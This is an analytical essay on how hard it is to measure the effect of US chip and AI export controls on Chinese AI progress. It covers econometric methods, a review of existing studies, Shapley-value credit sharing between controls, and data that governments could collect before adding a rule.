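Followers also gain from published research and ideas that spread between companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that these gains probably couldn't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, partly because a follower that learns a new method still needs about three months to train a model with it.

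Differences in staffing and salaries also make it harder to isolate the effect of chip controls. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian reports that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025 and that leading Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. Qian also says that the shortage of compute makes Chinese laboratories less attractive to work for. Some of the difference in staff is therefore an effect of the chip controls, and adjusting for it would hide part of what they achieved.

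### Four ways to estimate an effect

The simplest method compares China before and after a rule. In an invented example, Chinese models gain 10 points a year on some index before the rule and 12 points a year afterwards, so the rule seems to have done nothing. A difference-in-differences comparison also looks at countries the rule didn't affect. If their models went from 10 points a year to 15, then

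effect = (12 − 10) − (15 − 10) = −3 points a year

This adjustment assumes that Chinese progress would have sped up as much as everyone else's without the tighter controls. It matters because reasoning models arrived in September 2024, less than three months before BIS tightened its chip controls. Reasoning models have advanced more than twice as fast as other models on Epoch AI's index, so simply comparing the years before and after the change in controls would mostly measure the effect of their arrival.

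Difference-in-differences requires comparison countries that the controls didn't affect, and these are hard to find. Only the United States has a comparable AI industry, and chip controls affect it too. When Nvidia can't sell a scarce chip in China, it can sell the chip to an American company, which widens the gap between the two countries by helping the American industry. Malaysia and Singapore are also unsuitable, because Chinese companies rented chips there.

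Synthetic control tries to get round this by building an artificial China from a weighted average of other countries. The researcher picks weights that reproduce China's record before the rule, then checks whether the real China falls behind the artificial one afterwards. But an average can't exceed its highest member, so no mixture of France, Canada and South Korea will match a country whose models are better than all of theirs. There are also too few countries for a convincing test. Researchers usually repeat the calculation for each comparison country as if the rule had applied there, and see whether China's result stands out. With ten comparison countries, China would have the largest result by luck one time in eleven, or 9 per cent. Reaching the usual 5 per cent would take 19 comparison countries.

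It is hard to compare restricted companies with similar unrestricted ones, even though there are more companies than countries to choose from. The main chip rules cover every company headquartered in China, and the companies that US officials restricted by name are unusual because they were chosen for their technology or military ties. Studies of a single company make no such comparison. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) cited a strong model that Tencent had built with H20s, which were then legal, as evidence that the controls were failing. The case shows that Tencent could adapt, but not how much better its model would have been with H100s.

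Timing distorts the results of all four methods. Buyers stock up when they expect a rule. The Information reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of 2025, just before the US government required a licence. Comparing sales before and after that date overstates the loss of compute, because stockpiling inflated the earlier sales and the chips stayed in use. Model scores understate the effect of a control, because a company with a year's stock of chips may show no effect for a year. Limits on chipmaking equipment can take even longer to reduce the supply of chips.

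By the time a control's effect can be measured, another rule has usually arrived. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that its new defences cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. The remote-access rule took effect in the same season. If the gap widens in 2027, comparing dates won't show how much of the change came from losing access to rented chips and how much from losing access to Claude's answers.

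### What studies have measured

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 paper by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used company data to compare American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under US export controls with other firms. The affected suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover. They lost a combined $130 billion in market value, and their profits and employment fell. This is good evidence that the controls cut commercial ties and harmed American suppliers, but it doesn't show what the Chinese customers could no longer build.

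*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) examined whether programmers responded to American policy. It counted how often people copied projects on the code-sharing site GitHub each week around four policy dates between August 2022 and December 2024. It compared projects involving language models with all others, using the week before each date as the baseline.

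Those dates make such a comparison difficult. The first two are only 59 days apart, and less than eight weeks after the second, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which drew programmers around the world to language-model projects. The study also inferred regions from the time of day, which can't distinguish China from Singapore or Taiwan because they share a time zone. In any case, copying a project is a sign of interest rather than ability.

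Patents offer much more data. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) studied the American tariffs on China by comparing affected technical fields with unaffected ones, and the two countries with others, over the 20 months before and after. American patent applications in China fell by 40 per cent in the affected fields relative to those from other countries. Chinese applications in the United States fell by 30 per cent, and by a further 10 per cent over the following 20 months. Comparing many fields and countries made it possible to separate the effect of the tariffs from general trends. But the results may not apply to chip controls, and a company that files fewer patents abroad may know just as much as before.

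None of the three studies estimates how many months a control on AI chips delayed a Chinese AI model. The IFP calculation comes closer, but it is a model built on past trends, and its result depends on assumptions about compute and distillation that the studies don't test.

### Dividing the credit between two controls

Even if the total delay were known exactly, it would be hard to determine how much of it each control caused. Suppose, with invented figures, that chip controls alone would delay a rival by 6 months, controls on model weights alone by 1 month, and both together by 12 months. The separate effects add up to only 7 months, so the controls are complementary, and the other 5 months come from their interaction.

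One way to divide the 12 months is to consider every order in which the controls could be introduced and credit each control with the average delay it adds across those orders. This average is called the Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation.

| Order | Months credited to chip controls | Months credited to weight controls |
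|---|---|---|
| Chip controls first | 6 | 12 − 6 = 6 |
| Weight controls first | 12 − 1 = 11 | 1 |
| Average | 8.5 | 3.5 |

The shares add up to 12 months, with each control getting its separate effect plus half of the interaction. This splits the credit fairly, but it doesn't predict what would happen if a government dropped one of the controls. Dropping the weight controls would cut the delay from 12 months to 6, a loss of 6 months rather than their 3.5-month share. Dropping the chip controls would cut it to 1 month, a loss of 11 rather than 8.5. The two losses add up to 17 months because each includes the whole interaction.

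In this example, weight controls are therefore worth 1 month to a government with no other controls and 6 months to one that already restricts chips. The 3.5-month average applies to neither government, so an official deciding whether to add weight controls to existing chip controls should use the 6-month figure.

Calculating what each control achieved requires knowing the delay under every combination of controls. Two controls have four combinations (neither, each alone, and both), while four controls, on chips, weights, data and people, have 16. The United States has tried something close to chip controls alone since 2022 but has never tried weight controls alone, so its record doesn't include all the delays needed.

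### What to record before adding a control

The most useful data are those that a government can't recover later. It needs to know how much compute each large developer had before the rule, and it should start counting well before any announcement, because buyers will react to it. Sales figures aren't enough, since they miss rented and smuggled chips. Public sources are also incomplete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that its database covered only 10 to 20 per cent of Chinese computing performance, and suggested that export controls may have given owners another reason for secrecy, which would make the effect of those controls harder to measure.

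The government also needs to run a fixed set of private tests on every leading model, with the same budget for each, and to know when each model finished training and when it was released. To measure controls on distillation, it needs developers' records of suspicious accounts from before and after each new defence. Figures on staff numbers, pay and moves between countries would help separate the effects of chips from those of people.

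A government should then work out whether it could detect the effect it hopes for. Suppose the measured gap varies from one leading model to the next with a standard deviation of three months. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-month change at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher would need about 140 independent models from before the rule and 140 from after, but Chinese companies release only a handful of leading models a year. Four models from each period would be enough to detect a six-month change. A government that expects a control to add only one month cannot realistically confirm it from the gap between models, and should measure something the control affects more directly, such as attempted thefts or the price of smuggled chips.

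The design of a rule can also make it easier to study. The remote-access rule applies above 12 million TPP, so BIS could compare what Chinese customers do at data centers just above and just below that line. To do this, BIS would need to know how much each data center was renting out before November 2026. If many data centers are now slightly under the threshold, that would suggest they are splitting their business to avoid the rule, which would make the comparison less reliable.

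BIS could also learn more from inspections by choosing some sites at random. It mostly follows leads, so it learns little about sites that nobody has reported. If inspectors visited 100 randomly chosen sites and found chips missing at ten, BIS could estimate that chips were missing at between about 4 and 16 per cent of the sites on its list. If it repeated the visits a year after a new tracking rule, it could see whether the share had fallen.
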